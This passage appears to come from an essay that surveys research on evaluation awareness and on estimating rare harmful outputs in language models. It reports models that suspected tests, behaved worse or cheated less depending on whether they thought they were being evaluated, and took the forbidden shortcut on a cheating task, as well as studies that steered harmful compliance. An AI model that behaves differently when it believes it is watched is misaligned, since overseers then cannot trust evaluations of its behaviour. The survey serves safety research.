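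Most evidence about how language models react to implausible premises comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Developers often use invented scenarios in these tests.

### True news taken for fiction

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model did not accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only once it could look things up.

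Access to a search engine did not fully solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives examples of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found genuine news pages from 2026 and wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the leading language models, it described real ones as fictional projections. In a third case, it concluded that its search results were simulated and that someone was testing it, and it treated the correct date in the prompt as further evidence of a test.

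The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable. For example, it named the right person as head of the department, because the same person held the post in the supposed satire and in the real world.

In these cases, a model prefers a strange explanation to an ordinary one even though the premise is not improbable. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people use them for longer still, so a well-calibrated model would assign a high probability to the date being later than anything in its data. The model's prior seems to be wrong. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often wrongly concludes that it is in an evaluation. Gemini 3 can also reproduce a marker string from BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions, which suggests that Google trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. Training on many tests might well lead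 a model to expect more of them, though the marker string alone can't establish that.

### Making a test more realistic

A model can suspect a test because the details look fake or because the situation itself is unlikely. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to separate these causes (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They told each model that it was a research assistant inside the AI company Anthropic and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and wrote the software tools' outputs.

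The researchers ran these scenarios in Petri, an existing open-source simulator, and in a more realistic version that copied the tools of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They also had records of their own staff using Claude Code for ordinary work. They ran summaries of those tasks through the simulator so they could vary the environment while keeping the task the same.

On ordinary tasks, the better simulator was convincing. When shown one real record and one simulated one, most models identified the simulation less often than they would have by chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But every model tested this way still judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. The better simulator also reduced how often models mentioned being tested, but didn't eliminate it. Across all the scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7%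 of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

Souly and colleagues think that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet use models for such high-stakes tasks. The investor's news report has the same problem. Correcting the typeface and the minister's name does not make parliament any more likely to ban the product.

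Models can also accept a strange explanation for one part of a scenario but not the rest. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, has a separate category for agents that treat their environment as simulated. They do so mostly because the clock moves forward each time they use a tool, but they never treat the people, the data or the situation as invented for them.

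### What the model thinks the test is for

In the running example, belief in an intruder changes the forecast only because he plans to ruin the company. Similarly, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour only if it has some idea of what the test rewards.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the evaluation's objective incorrectly. Adding a statement to the prompt that the model was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Adding a correct or an incorrect objective shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

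*models may behave worse when eval aware* reports a similar pattern in Gemini. The model sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that a scenario was contrived. It had typically concluded that the scenario was a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or a simulation in which its actions had no consequences.

A newer model seems to behave differently when merely told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative.

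Other researchers have edited a model's reasoning directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the thought of being tested and decreased when they inserted it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later study of open-weight reasoning models in which the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers. The effect of such edits can therefore vary greatly between models.

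### Guesses are not posterior probabilities

Domination is a claim about probabilities, and a model's writing is weak evidence of the probabilities it is using. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was likely fictional. The model might have assigned this a probability of 60% or 99.9%, or it might have been repeating a phrase common in its training data.

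Asking a model whether it believes a scenario doesn't settle the matter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated a scenario as a fiction-writing exercise. The paper notes that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks, so the question itself can influence the answer. It is also unclear whether a model in such a case believes the scenario, is playing a role or is knowingly writing fiction. If it is writing fiction, it is treating an asserted premise as a supposition without telling the user.

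*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models. Given one evaluation prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the best classifier for each model scored the evaluation prompt higher more than 70% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about whether a prompt is an evaluation, but this result doesn't show what probability the model assigns to being tested.

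*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more elaborate measure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is a share of transcripts, not the probability the model gave to being tested. cheema objects that the system card includes little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

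These experiments differ greatly from the hundred-coin example. Tests of language models are common, so "this is a test" should have a far higher prior than one in a trillion, and the scenarios are far more likely than 2^-100. The experiments also don't measure how a model's suspicion grows as the premise becomes rarer, and that growth produces domination.

A closer test would describe the erasure device and the intruder, state the intruder's prior probability, and ask for the share price after n fair coins had all landed heads. Researchers would raise n from 1 to 100 and ask each question twice, once with the heads as a report and once as a supposition. A model that applied the ratio formula to the report would forecast a price below 50 from 41 coins onwards. If it treated the supposition as an intervention, its forecast for that form would stay near 100.

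### The cost of simulating a rare event

Even an oracle with exact probabilities has to calculate E(F given E), and the simplest way is rejection sampling. The oracle simulates worlds at random according to its beliefs, discards those without an erasure and averages the share price in the rest. It needs about 1/P(E) simulations for each world it keeps.

With a hundred coins and the usual intruder, P(E) is about 5 × 10^-13, and nearly all of that probability comes from the intruder. The oracle would need an average of two trillion simulations to find one with an erasure, which would take about half an hour at a billion simulations a second. That simulation would almost certainly include the intruder. Without the intruder, the oracle would need about 10^30 simulations, which would take 40 trillion years at the same rate.

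Importance sampling lets the oracle avoid waiting for erasures to occur by chance. The oracle draws worlds from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which erasures are common. It then weights each world by its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal. With enough draws, the weighted average approaches the correct conditional expectation if the proposal can produce every kind of world that affects it.

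How many draws are enough depends on the proposal. Suppose the designer uses one that always produces an erasure and includes the intruder once in a million draws. Each ordinary world then has a weight of about 8 × 10^-31, and each world with an intruder has a weight of 5 × 10^-13 / 10^-6, or 5 × 10^-7. If the oracle draws 1,000 worlds, there is a 99.9% chance that none contains an intruder, and it answers 100. If one does, it outweighs all the others and the oracle answers about 0. The proposal acts as a hidden ranking of the hypotheses, and it gives the investor the number she wants only until the oracle draws a world with an intruder.

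A proposal distribution can make the rare event frequent and still miss an important part of it. A few samples then have enormous weights, or the estimate collapses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

The method works well when a good proposal is available. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when 10,000 answers to each were sampled at random. To estimate such risks with fewer samples, they altered a model's internal activations so that it complied more often, sampled from this unsafe version and reweighted the results. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling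 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. They also blended the original model into the proposal, so that any answer the original could give remained possible.

### Estimating without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes ways to estimate the risk that an AI that behaves well in testing will cause a catastrophe on some extremely rare input, even if no search has found such an input. The methods model how activations are distributed inside the network and use this to estimate how likely a dangerous combination of activations is. When the paper was published, these methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

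Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often a random input would make a particular word or symbol a language model's top prediction. They used small models with one, two and four layers. The targets had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they checked with about four billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target, did better than extrapolating from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and both did better than plain sampling.

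Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets because it found no input that produced them. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method uses splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method had lower error than the extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. The extrapolation method's high estimates became an advantage when the score penalised underestimates much more heavily.

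To apply splitting to the coins, the oracle simulates 1,000 worlds, keeps those in which the first coin lands heads, copies them until it has 1,000 again, and moves on to the next coin. After a hundred rounds it has found a hundred heads with about 100,000 simulated tosses instead of 10^30. But there is only a one in a billion chance that the original 1,000 worlds include an intruder. In almost every run, the oracle would therefore put the probability of an erasure at about 8 × 10^-31, when it is really 5 × 10^-13, and would forecast a price of 100. The estimate of P(E) is correct on average only because about one run in a billion gives a far higher estimate.

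*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that samples only from the original model, without a separate proposal, and shifts effort towards partial texts that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Such a method also depends on recognising those partial texts, and it may miss one in which an intruder has not yet acted.

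The center's newer paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't use samples. It starts with a summary of the input distribution, such as its averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer of a network changes that summary. The researchers tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities down to a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller.

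That is still only about 10^-8, and the networks had random weights. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to trained networks, where the method would need to account for the structure produced by training. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the larger aim of an algorithm that calculates a particular network's expected behaviour from an explanation of that network.

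In principle, such an explanation could be used to estimate probabilities even smaller than that of a hundred heads. The center's essay on tail risk describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, which can be calculated without finding an example. But if there is a one in a trillion chance that some common cause activates all 20 together, the true probability is at least 10^-12. The calculation would then be too low by a factor of at least 10^28, for the same reason that the hundred coins are a poor guide to how often an intruder erases an answer.
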